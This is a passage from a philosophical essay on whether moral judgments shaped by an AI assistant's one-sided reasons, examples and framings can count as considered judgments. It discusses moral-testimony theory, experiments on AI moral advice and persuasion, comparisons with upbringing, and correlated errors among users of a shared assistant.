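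Many changes of mind have more than one cause. Ana may accept the rule partly because the argument seems good and partly because the assistant, which has taught her so much medicine, endorses it. Some philosophers speak of deference only when an adviser's word overrides all of a person's other reasons. Landes and colleagues use the term whenever the adviser's word carries considerable weight, so in their sense Ana can be deferring and convinced at once. Suppose she starts out 50 percent confident in the rule. If the assistant's verdict alone would have raised her to 75 percent, and the verdict with its reasons raised her to 80, then the reasons added only 5 of the 30 points. Nobody can measure this for Ana, but an experiment can estimate it for a group by giving some people the verdict with its reasons and others only the verdict.

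### Hills on moral deference

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls moral claims that come without reasons "pure moral testimony". Sliwa quotes one of Hills's examples in *Changing Minds and Hearts*. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find deferring like this troubling, although they see nothing wrong with deferring to somebody about the tax code.

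Hills's explanation is that Eleanor may have gained knowledge but not moral understanding. To understand why a claim *p* is true, a person must grasp the reason *q* that makes it true, and Hills treats this grasp as a set of six abilities. The person can follow someone else's explanation of *p* and give one in her own words. She can conclude that *p* from *q*, and supply *q* when given *p*. She can also draw the conclusion and supply the reason in similar cases.

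Suppose the assistant tells Ana that a 30-year-old should get the bed before a 70-year-old because the younger patient would gain more years. If Ana merely trusts the assistant, she can repeat both the judgment and the reason. But if the patients were 50 and 55, and the younger one had a failing heart, she might have to ask the assistant again. Hills thinks people learn to judge new cases through practice, and that testimony seldom passes on this ability. In a later paper, *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills distinguishes transmission, in which a learner takes a claim on trust and gets second-hand knowledge, from propagation, a way of teaching that gives her first-hand knowledge.

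Understanding is valuable on this view because it helps a person judge new cases, and because an action has moral worth only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because somebody told him to, he does the right thing but not for the right reason. Hills also reports Robert Howell's alternative explanation, which is that someone who takes a moral belief on trust may lack the feelings and motives that normally accompany it, and that the belief may remain isolated from her others. Hills replies that this need not happen, and that a person could start with a true belief and integrate it later.

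Other philosophers defend deference. Sliwa argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that relying on others is no more problematic in morality than elsewhere. She points out that some of the troubling examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as whether they may kill the innocent. Their ignorance is alarming, but asking someone is a sensible remedy. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of acting wrongly, which sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert.

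Hills accepts that some people may have good reason to defer to others. Her example, taken from Karen Jones, is Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising its subtler forms. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that a person should perhaps almost always defer when finding out for herself would be burdensome. He insists only that it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony yields at best knowledge, but argues that there is no reason to think people who ignore it will understand more. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the appeal to understanding and the other main explanations for suspicion of moral testimony, but still defends a moderate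 form of that suspicion.

This debate is mainly about whether Ana may believe or act on the assistant's word. Whether she may use the resulting judgment as starting data is a separate question, and deference is harder to defend there. Rawls wanted judgments that show a person's own moral capacities, but a verdict Ana takes on trust mainly shows her skill at choosing advisers. If she defers about 20 patients, all 20 verdicts come from the same source, and a principle that fits them fits the assistant's views. So even if Enoch is right and Ana ought to defer in an emergency, she should not count the verdict among her considered judgments. She could still treat it as evidence, weighted by how reliable the assistant is.

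A person can also begin a conversation by deferring and end it convinced. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. This may fit many conversations with an assistant, since Ana can ask why, object, and test the answer against another patient's case. Experimenters have begun to test whether people who take moral advice from AI systems respond to the reasons at all.

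### Whether reasons add to the persuasion

Landes and colleagues ran three studies in Britain, using everyday dilemmas between self-interest and concern for others. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a scale from −50, the egoistic option, to 50, the altruistic one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the advice beforehand in four-sentence passages, each arguing for one option.

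In Study 1, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as slightly more reliable, at 57.6 against 51.1 out of 100. Some of them may have doubted the label. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that people could tell human-written justifications from those written by a language model at a rate above chance but below 75 percent.

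Study 2 tested whether a system's past performance matters. First, 490 people judged either the laptop case or one about a used car. They then questioned a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated its advice −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38.0 for the helpful version. Finally, everyone read one of the prepared passages, supposedly from AdviceAI, and judged their original case again.

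Their judgments changed by 18.5 points on average. The gap between people who read egoistic and altruistic advice widened by about 24 points among users of the helpful version and about 29 among users of the useless one, but this difference was not significant. People may still care how good an adviser is. The useless version's rating had risen to 0.6 by the end, after the sensible passage, so participants may have decided that it had improved.

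In Study 3, all 663 participants used the helpful version and then read egoistic advice. The study varied whether the advice came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The passage without reasons gave a recommendation and restated the dilemma to fill the remaining space. The absurd passage warned that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

The type of reason accounted for about 10 percent of the relevant variation in how judgments changed (a partial eta squared of 0.10), and the absurd reasons produced this effect. People who read the recommendation without reasons moved 6.9 points towards it, and good reasons did not move people significantly further. People who read absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from the advice. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer when advice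 "seems good enough" and stop deferring when they see a warning sign.

The study's failure to find a difference between good reasons and no reasons is weak evidence that none exists. Across the two groups, the average judgment fell 8.4 points, from 25.3 to 16.9. If the group without reasons moved by 6.9, the group with good reasons must have moved by roughly 10. That 3-point advantage would be nearly half the effect of the recommendation alone, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect it.

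The passage without reasons was not perfectly neutral either. It mentioned the agreement with the uncle only in passing and ended with the chance to sell the laptop for $300. A participant could have thought about the extra money and changed her mind for a reason of her own. That would not be deference, even though the assistant gave her no argument.

A larger experiment on the bridge version of the trolley problem found much the same. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reused two of ChatGPT's answers from their 2023 study, removing the argument for some participants. They analysed responses from 1,269 participants who could identify both the advice and its source. Among those told that ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger, 70 percent approved of pushing him if the answer included an argument and 77 percent if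 it did not. When ChatGPT advised against it, the figures were 27 and 23 percent. Neither difference was significant. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that people take advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

Participants' opinions of the advice don't reliably show what moved them. Krügel and colleagues found that participants who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when identical advice came from a "moral advisor", even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Perhaps they looked for a justification after following it. In Landes and colleagues' third study, people who read good reasons reported more rethinking than people who read none, but their judgments did not shift significantly more.

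These experiments leave open the possibility that arguments sometimes convince people. Most people already know that $300 is more than $200, or that five lives are more than one, so a passage that repeats such reasons may add little. Over a year, though, Ana may have come across arguments she would never have thought of.

### A study in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report that an AI system influenced people considerably more when it gave reasons. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people hear others give the same wrong answer before giving their own. In Moscow, 165 people rated the acts in 18 dilemmas, mostly of the trolley type, from "completely unacceptable" to "absolutely necessary". A control group answered without influence. A second group joined a video call with six actors who gave scripted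 answers. The other participants believed they were hearing an autonomous AI system, but the researchers' assistant was playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. These messages gave either an answer alone or an answer with one or two sentences of justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people think.

The researchers measured conformity by how far a person's ratings were from a set of predicted answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average score was 1.56 with the answers alone and 1.23 with the justified answers, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. The group with human actors averaged 1.12, which was not significantly different from the group that heard justifications. But 56 percent of the answers people gave aloud in front of the actors differed from what they wrote privately, compared with 2.6 percent with the justified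 AI answers. Venerina and colleagues infer that the justifications changed what people thought, whereas the actors mostly changed what they said.

It is hard to know how much weight to put on this result. The paper states that the predicted answers came from the control group, yet the scripted answers were supposed to contradict that group. Taken literally, this would mean that a participant with a low score had stuck to ordinary opinion and resisted the AI. The researchers may have meant distance from the scripted answers, but they are also inconsistent about which way the script leaned. They describe it as deontological, then quote a message in favour of saving more lives and discuss the AI as pushing people towards utilitarian decisions. They also did not measure people's judgments beforehand, and the justified messages were longer than the bare ones.

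The interviews offer some evidence that justifications had an effect. People who heard answers without justifications tended to dismiss the system as soulless or insufficiently trained. One participant who heard justifications had thought an act was categorically wrong until the AI described everyone involved as being in the same position.

If the effect is real, it doesn't have to conflict with the British results. The type of dilemma cannot fully explain the difference, since Krügel and colleagues also used a trolley case and found no benefit from arguments. But participants in Moscow repeatedly heard a strange voice contradict common opinion, and without an explanation they could easily conclude that it was faulty. Landes and colleagues' participants had just received several useful answers from AdviceAI, and each recommendation favoured an option that many people would at least consider.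 A justification might therefore have removed a reason for distrust in Moscow that the British participants didn't have.

On this reading, a justification can increase an AI system's influence without convincing anyone, because it reassures people that the system is working properly and they then defer to it. A better test of whether people are convinced would be to compare how they respond to a sound argument and to an equally fluent one that contains a subtle mistake. If people are weighing the reasons, the sound argument should persuade more of them.

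### Sound arguments, skewed selection

The objection still fails if the assistant gave Ana an unrepresentative set of reasons, even if she weighed them and each was sound. Suppose there are exactly ten good considerations about the life-years rule, five on each side.

| For the rule | Against the rule |
|---|---|
| More years of life are a greater benefit | Survival estimates are often wrong for individuals |
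| Young people have had less chance to live | The rule passes over disabled patients with shorter lives ahead |
| A clear number leaves less room for favouritism | Poor people tend to die younger, so they lose again |
| Younger patients more often have small children | Every patient stands to lose all the life he has left |
| People who did not know their own age might choose it | The sickest patients have the most urgent need |

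The assistant presents all five on the left and the first one on the right. Suppose that each consideration deserves the same weight, that they are independent, and that each multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 1.5. If Ana starts undecided, the odds that she should give the rule are

$$1.5^{5-5} = 1 \quad \text{after all ten,}$$

$$1.5^{5-1} \approx 5.1 \quad \text{after the six she heard.}$$

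Odds of 1 correspond to a confidence of 50 percent, and odds of 5.1 to about 84 percent. Ana weighed each of the six correctly, and she didn't defer. She may even think she has heard both sides, since the assistant raised a real difficulty with survival estimates.

If the assistant had drawn six of the ten at random, it would have had a 2.4 percent chance (5 of 210 possible draws) of getting all five on the left and one on the right. Someone who knew all ten would suspect the assistant of favoring one side, but Ana has seen only the six, so she can't tell whether the rule is really that much better or the assistant left out four objections.

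The prepared passages in Landes and colleagues' studies each select reasons for one side. The passage for selling the laptop online mentions the market opportunity, the uses of an extra $100 and the uncle's likely understanding, but not that the seller gave his word. The passage for selling to the uncle praises trust and integrity, and mentions money only to play it down. Even if giving good reasons had proved far more persuasive than giving none, reasonable points could still have led participants on the two sides to opposite conclusions.

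This revives the argument for excluding Ana's judgment, which requires that exposure would have produced the judgment whether or not it was correct. Each reason she heard bears on the merits of the rule, but the selection of reasons may not have depended on those merits. If an assistant that leaned towards lotteries would have given her the five considerations on the right and one on the left, she would have become just as confident in rejecting the rule, again by good reasoning. The abilities Hills describes don't protect against this, because Ana can explain her reasons in her own words and apply them to new patients without ever discovering what she has not heard.

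Every adviser has to leave things out, as a defender of the assistant could point out, and presenting both sides equally would not always be better. If nine of the ten considerations had favoured the rule, the full set would have justified a confidence of about 96 percent, but an assistant that gave Ana one from each side would have left her at 50. A selection is at fault when it misrepresents the full set, and a balanced one can do that too. A one-sided list is therefore no proof of distortion, since the merits may be one-sided as well. But a defender who makes this reply concedes that sound reasons are not enough, because somebody also has to defend the selection.

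### Examples and framings

Examples can be just as unrepresentative, and they affect a person's sense of what a typical case looks like. Suppose that 20 of every 100 decisions about beds on Ana's ward are simple, in that the patients differ greatly in age and in little else. The other 80 are complicated, because the patients also differ in how sick they are, how long they have waited or whether they have a disability. If Ana judged freely, she would agree with the life-years rule in all the simple cases and half the complicated ones, or 60 out of 100. But her assistant has shown her 90 simple cases and 10 complicated ones. She agrees with the rule in 95 of these, and the rule begins to seem to her to have only a few odd exceptions.

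None of this requires her to defer to the assistant, because she reached every verdict herself. Only the choice of cases, which she had no occasion to think about, bypassed her reasoning. The resulting conviction may therefore feel more like her own than one she got from an argument. But she can still compare the examples she remembers with the patients she has seen on the ward and notice that they differ.

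A framing decides which quantities a person compares. The table below describes one invented pair of patients in four ways, all of them accurate.

| What Ana compares | 30-year-old | 70-year-old | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained from treatment | 40 | 12 | 30-year-old |
| Share of remaining life at stake | All of it | All of it | Neither |
| Likely survival without the bed | 2 days | 6 hours | 70-year-old |
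| Time already spent waiting | 1 hour | 9 hours | 70-year-old |

An assistant that describes the patients only by the first row also affects how Ana treats later arguments and examples. If she is comparing totals of years, she may see the point that both patients would lose everything as sentimental, because it changes neither total. She may then leave it out of the pool instead of weighing it and finding it weak.

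An argument can also introduce a framing. When Venerina and colleagues asked about disagreements with the AI, one participant recalled that it had led them to think of an act as murder. Calling the act murder is partly a reason against it and partly a new description of it, and anyone who accepts that description has almost accepted that the act is wrong.

Of the three channels, framings leave a judgment most open to challenge. If the assistant has omitted an opposing argument, Ana can weigh it when she hears it later. Examples are harder to correct, but she can add cases from her own experience. A framing influences what she counts as a relevant argument or a similar case, so it can weaken both ways of correcting her judgment. This ranking depends on how well a person can check each influence. None of these experiments measured whether framings shift judgments further than arguments or examples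 do.

It also assumes that she has weighed the arguments. If she accepted a conclusion because the assistant sounded competent, that conclusion is open to challenge, however good the argument was. A framing does little harm, though, if she has considered other descriptions and has a reason to prefer it. Ana may well lack such a reason, because her assistant argued for choosing the larger total of years but assumed without argument that she should compare totals.

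## Whether AI influence differs from upbringing and education

Long before Ana used an assistant, other people were choosing her reasons, examples and framings. Her parents told her which acts were unkind, her school picked the novels she read, and her friends laughed at some things and not at others. None of them gave her a representative sample of moral considerations. A defender of her life-years rule can use this to make what we can call the parity argument:

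1. Every considered judgment owes something to other people's influence, through parents, schools, religion, books and friends.
2. If such influence disqualified a judgment, no considered judgments would be left.
3. Some judgments do qualify.
4. So such influence does not by itself disqualify a judgment.
5. An AI assistant's influence is not relevantly different.
6. So it does not by itself disqualify a judgment either.

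This argument is a reply to the premise that a judgment is distorted if exposure would have produced it whatever its merits. Upbringing often works in the same way. The first four steps are hard to fault, but they establish less than they may seem to. Ben's hypnotist was also another person, and his influence disqualified Ben's judgment, or at least gave us strong reason to doubt it. The argument therefore depends on step 5.

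One objection to step 5 is that nobody can do without an upbringing. A child whom nobody taught would have few moral judgments to start from, so philosophers have to accept what parents and schools supply, whereas Ana could discard everything she got from the assistant and still have plenty to start from. But a judgment does not become credible because we can't avoid relying on it. If judgments from upbringing are evidence of what is right, the reason must be something else, such as the parents' experience or the child's later chances to test what they said. An assistant's influence might have similar merits.

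### Rawls on moral education

The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) describes how people would acquire a sense of justice, in three stages, in a society that already followed Rawls's principles. The first stage is the morality of authority. A small child cannot assess his parents' rules and does not yet have the concept of a justification. He accepts the rules because he loves and trusts his parents, and he came to love them because they clearly loved him first. In the second stage, the morality of association, he learns what people expect of a good pupil, teammate, colleague or citizen. Other people teach him this partly by approving and disapproving of what he does, and he learns to see things from their points of view by cooperating with them. In the last stage, the morality of principles, he understands the principles of justice and becomes attached to them.

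Even in Rawls's ideal society, then, everyone starts out deferring to people they did not choose and cannot question. If that disqualified their later judgments, none of them would have any considered judgments. Ana was already an adult when she started using the assistant, and she could argue with it.

Rawls notes, however, that people sometimes doubt their moral attitudes when they reflect on where those attitudes came from. If someone's scruples are largely due to accidents of early childhood, family history and class, and nothing else can be said for them, Rawls sees no reason why they should govern that person's life. He gives causes a larger role here than in 1951, when he said they were irrelevant.

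In a just society, he thinks, teachers would give reasons as far as a child could understand them. They would not exploit human weakness, or instill a sense of justice just to make people obey rules that serve those in authority. As adults, people could set out the reasons for their convictions themselves.

A human teacher can fail these conditions, and an AI system might meet some of them. Ana's assistant gave her reasons that she can restate. It may also have exploited a weakness or served somebody's interests, depending on the assistant. The conditions therefore support step 5 only for influences that resemble a good education, which many upbringings do not.

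Rawls adds that people can settle doubts about their moral education by checking whether their convictions match the principles they would choose in the original position. But the design of the original position relies on considered judgments. Seydi (2024), in *A Critique of Reflective Equilibrium's Initial Credibility*, argues that these judgments can bias that design. Seydi's example is that Rawls makes the parties heads of families, whose interests may differ from those of other family members. Someone whose upbringing had taught her not to notice this difference could pass Rawls's check easily.

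### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he asks how people can go on believing what they were brought up to believe once they know that their upbringing is why they believe it. His examples extend beyond politics and religion.

In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work, mainly because moving to Europe seemed more exciting. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a truth was analytic, meaning true by virtue of the meanings of words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), or synthetic, meaning true for some more substantial reason. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, rejected this distinction. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments, read articles on both sides and concluded that Quine was wrong. But he noticed that most philosophers of his generation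 who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and he could not believe this was an accident.

Cohen states the problem as an argument with three premises. First, it is irrational to believe *p* rather than a rival claim *q* if you know that you lack good reason to. Second, you lack good reason if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds for *p* are better than other people's grounds for *q*. Third, people can often see that they believe *p* because of their upbringing, not because anyone gave them better grounds than believers in *q* have. It follows that many beliefs from upbringing are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, and found it puzzling that we do not usually think such beliefs irrational.

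Ana is in much the same position as Cohen, who had also examined his reasons. She may think she knows a deeper case for the life-years rule than most people do. Cohen considers this defence for his own beliefs and rejects it, because someone on the other side probably knows an equally deep case for the opposite view. If Ana had a twin whose assistant leaned towards lotteries, the twin could likewise claim to know a deeper case for lotteries than most people do.

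Cohen's example supports step 5, but it does not help Ana much. It may show only that she and Cohen are both in a bad position. Someone who accepts his argument could respect parity by rejecting the judgments from upbringing too.

The second premise suggests a less drastic response. Cohen says that someone who learned that the earth is round need not worry that different teachers would have taught him that it is flat, because his grounds are overwhelming. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post, similarly says that the Oxford example needs more detail. If Cohen thinks that Harvard's reasons are equally weighty when considered impartially, and that each side just knows its own reasons better, this should undermine his belief. Boot's essay, also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, goes further and argues that Cohen's argument is fallacious. On any of these views, Ana has a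 good reason to find out how strong the case for lotteries is.

This may be harder for Ana than it was for Cohen. He could read Quine and see that philosophers from Harvard disagreed with him. Without that disagreement, he might never have suspected that Oxford had influenced him. If most people learned from the same assistant, Ana might not meet anyone who had learned something else. Cohen thinks an imaginary twin should trouble us as much as a real one, but it is hard to weigh the reasons of someone you have to invent.

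### A shared teacher

An assistant can have far more users than any school has pupils. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Many of them presumably ask only about things like recipes or spreadsheets, so the figure overstates ChatGPT's moral influence, but even a small fraction of 1.2 billion is a large number of people.

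Ana's own judgment does not get worse because other people use the same product. The size of the audience matters when she looks to others for confirmation. Suppose *n* people judge the same question, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average judgment is then only as informative as that of this many independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

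If users picked up a leaning from the same assistant, their errors would be correlated, and they would count as fewer independent judges. When errors are unrelated, 1,000 people count as 1,000 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.01, they count as about 91, and with a correlation of 0.1, about 10. At 0.1, adding more people hardly helps, because no group, however large, could count as more than 10.

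A state church can create the same problem, and the Catholic Church also has more than a billion members. A church's teaching, though, reaches most people through local priests and parents, who alter it along the way. A national broadcaster is a closer counterpart, since everyone receives the same programme, but critics can watch it too and reply in public. An assistant needs no intermediaries and its conversations are private, but its answers vary with how people ask, as Tennant and colleagues found when they reversed the order of the reasons. These differences affect the size of the correlation, but they don't make a shared assistant a different kind of influence from a shared church.

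There are also rival assistants. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google says a billion people use its Gemini app every month, and that Meta has claimed more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI. These figures are monthly, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly one. Competition could give Ana her equivalent of Harvard, as long as the rivals don't all lean the same way.

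There is some evidence that different AI models tend to prefer the same moral outlooks. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) tested six American and Chinese models on 18 dilemmas, each in a short, a medium and a long version. For every dilemma, the models ranked and scored five outcomes that represented different moral outlooks. All six rated the outcomes based on care and virtue most highly and marked down the libertarian ones. However, three of the models came from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek, so the six represented only three developers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the dilemmas. If it described the libertarian outcomes unattractively, all six models might have marked them down for that reason.

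*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, tested models from six developers in the United States, France and China on 90 short stories that other researchers had validated. Each model rated every story five times, scoring how wrong the behaviour was from 0 to 4. The models' moral profiles were mostly similar. On average, they judged unfairness most severely, at 2.86, and disloyalty least severely, at 1.50. They differed more over loyalty, authority and sanctity than over harm and fairness, and their overall averages ranged from 2.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.69 for DeepSeek V3.

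Newer models may have different profiles from the ones in these experiments. Models with similar profiles can also disagree about a particular case, as the two OpenAI models did when they gave very different advice about the footbridge. And agreement among models is unremarkable when most people agree too, for instance that cheating is wrong. Still, the results give Ana a reason not to treat a second assistant as an independent opinion, just as she would have a reason not to treat a second newspaper as one if its editors went to the same schools as those of the first.

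### Interests, hidden reasons and tailoring

A company that builds an assistant may have an interest in what its users come to believe. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. They raise this as a danger and do not claim to have observed it.

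A state church's interest is often more obvious, because a church that teaches people to obey it benefits directly when they believe the teaching. The leaders of David's sect chose their teachings for this purpose. Rawls's contrast between education and a device for securing obedience applies to both, as does the principle that the powerful may not manufacture acceptance of their own power. A developer's interest raises the same kind of suspicion, but only about judgments in which the developer has a stake. The company behind Ana's assistant has an obvious stake in whether she thinks governments should restrict AI. It probably has little stake in who gets a hospital bed, but it may want her to enjoy the conversations, which could make the assistant too agreeable on any subject.

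Opacity is a weaker reason to treat AI differently. O'Doherty and colleagues describe models as more of a black box when they answer without showing any reasoning, and they cite research suggesting that a model's internal processing can contradict its answer. So Ana can't be sure that the reasons she read produced the advice. But she couldn't be sure of this with her mother's advice either, and her mother might not have known what produced it.

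In some ways an assistant is easier to examine than a parent. Ana can reread a year of conversations with it, but she has forgotten most of her childhood. Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. But Ana can't see what the developer trained the assistant to do, or which other answers it might have given. A church, by contrast, usually has to state its doctrine to teach it, so outsiders can at least find out what it wants people to believe.

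Assistants can also adapt to the individual. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment used each person's first rating to decide which way to push her. Adaptation is not a fault in itself. Rawls wanted parents to suit their rules to a child's understanding, and a good tutor looks for the example that will help a particular pupil. But it becomes a reason for suspicion when an adviser, whether an assistant or a charismatic tutor, adapts to something like loneliness or a wish for praise, because what works on a lonely person may have nothing to do with what is right.

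An AI assistant seems new in that it can talk with each person privately, as a tutor does, and reach as many people as a broadcaster. It could lead a billion people towards the same conclusion by different routes, and none of them would hear the others' conversations. This is perhaps the best candidate for a difference in kind, although a state church with compulsory confession has something similar, since its priests hear each person in private, adapt their advice and follow a common doctrine. The assistant works on a larger scale and relies on fewer people who might refuse to go along.

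### Whether AI persuades more strongly

The evidence on persuasive strength appears to conflict. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, found no meaningful difference between the effects of AI and human advice in four studies. The first used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Advice to follow moral rules made people more likely to do so, while advice to pursue the best consequences had little effect. The second used twenty everyday dilemmas, in which both altruistic and egoistic advice influenced decisions. In the third, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it. In the fourth, participants received advice after deciding, and many changed their minds when it opposed their decision.

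Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI was clearly more persuasive than people. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

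| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours before the first experiment and competed for cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

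The AI did better because it could write more, and faster, which makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. They show that an AI persuades more when it can say more, which is compatible with Wolff's finding that advice has no more effect when it comes from an AI. However, policy proposals depend on facts more than most moral dilemmas do, so a large number of facts may matter less to Ana.

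A sound argument should persuade people, so strong persuasion alone is not a sign of distortion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which is more worrying. Participants could hardly detect inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But the number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive, so the difference is one of degree, with the AI having more of an advantage that human persuaders already use.

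Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect on opinions that lasts for months.

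A child's upbringing lasts for years and comes from people the child loves. Cohen suspected that Oxford's arguments owed some of their force to the personal relationships that came with them. The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were strangers to the participants, and the researchers caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. Their results show that an AI can be more persuasive than a stranger in a quarter of an hour, but not that it can outdo a parent or an admired tutor. They also leave open whether the small effects would add up over a year of conversations.

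### When the unexposed judgment is worse

Ana's earlier judgment, which the comparison has so far treated as the one at risk, may already have been distorted by prejudice. Suppose her family believed that alcoholics bring their illnesses on themselves, and a year ago she would have put a patient with alcoholic liver disease at the end of any queue. The assistant described such patients as it described everyone else, by their remaining years of life. This framing hid who had waited longest, but it also led Ana to stop thinking about whether patients with alcoholic liver disease deserved treatment.

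Seydi gives a general reason to expect such cases. Drawing on the linguist Norman Fairclough, Seydi argues that powerful groups can maintain their position by making it look like common sense, so even calm and confident judgments may serve their interests. Seydi thinks reflective equilibrium will not reliably remove these judgments without an added constraint aimed at identifying them. Seydi also recommends contact with diverse opinions, which can expose assumptions that everyone in a group shares. An assistant could provide such contact to someone whose neighbours all think alike, if it presents different outlooks rather than one outlook in several voices.

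AI conversations can also make people's beliefs worse. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which such conversations led people to give up conspiracy theories and others in which people adopted them. In their own experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones.

Even an assistant that improves every user's judgment can make the group worse at finding the truth. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a moral question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 98 percent of the time. Now suppose they all adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time. Each person has become more reliable, but the majority is now right only 80 percent of the time, because they all make the same mistakes and can no longer correct one another.

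This result depends on the errors having been independent. If all 101 people had grown up with the same prejudice, and their shared answer was right 60 percent of the time, the majority would have been no more reliable than any one of them. The assistant would then improve both the individuals and the group. Whether exposure helps depends partly on how varied people's mistakes were before it, so people who have never used an AI system should not be treated as a neutral standard.

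### The same messages from a person

Whether an influence is artificial makes no difference in itself. Suppose Ana learns that her AI assistant was actually a retired doctor who typed every message himself. She still read the same arguments, examples and framings in the same order. The discovery doesn't correct any distortion they caused in her view of hospital beds, and she would have learned just as much from a machine that sent the same messages.

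Unlike a real assistant, the doctor could not have advised a billion other people, and no company would have trained him. Step 5 of the parity argument is therefore too strong as stated, because an AI system can have a suspicious feature to a much greater degree than most parents or teachers do. But each feature casts doubt on different judgments. The assistant's wide reach weakens the support Ana gets from other users who agree with her. Its developer's interests cast the most doubt on her opinions about AI companies. Neither is much reason to doubt the life-years rule itself, which is suspect mainly because the reasons, examples and framings behind it were one-sided. The rule would be suspect for the same reason if the doctor had supplied them.

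## Tests for distortion

The life-years rule is suspect because the assistant gave Ana one-sided reasons, examples and framings, but that does not tell her whether to trust the rule. She needs a test, meaning a procedure she can carry out that tends to give different results for distorted and undistorted judgments.

She must be able to use the test without already knowing which rule is right, since she wants starting data to find that out. The test must also keep judgments that changed for good reasons. She can't exclude every AI-shaped judgment, because an assistant that corrected a false survival rate would have shaped her judgment too. Finally, the test must leave her some judgments to start from. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) points out that political convictions are largely products of history, and of an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests. Williams adds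 that this gives us "no reason to end up with none, or with someone else's".

Any test will sometimes flag an undistorted judgment (a false alarm) or pass a distorted one (a miss). The cases of Ben, David and Clara can help show how often a test does this. A good test should flag the judgments of Ben, whose hypnotist drew his rule from a hat, and David, whose sect teaches whatever keeps its members obedient. It should pass Clara's, at least if her novel taught her something true about old patients. People can agree on these verdicts even if they disagree about who should get the bed.

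### Endorsing a judgment after learning its history

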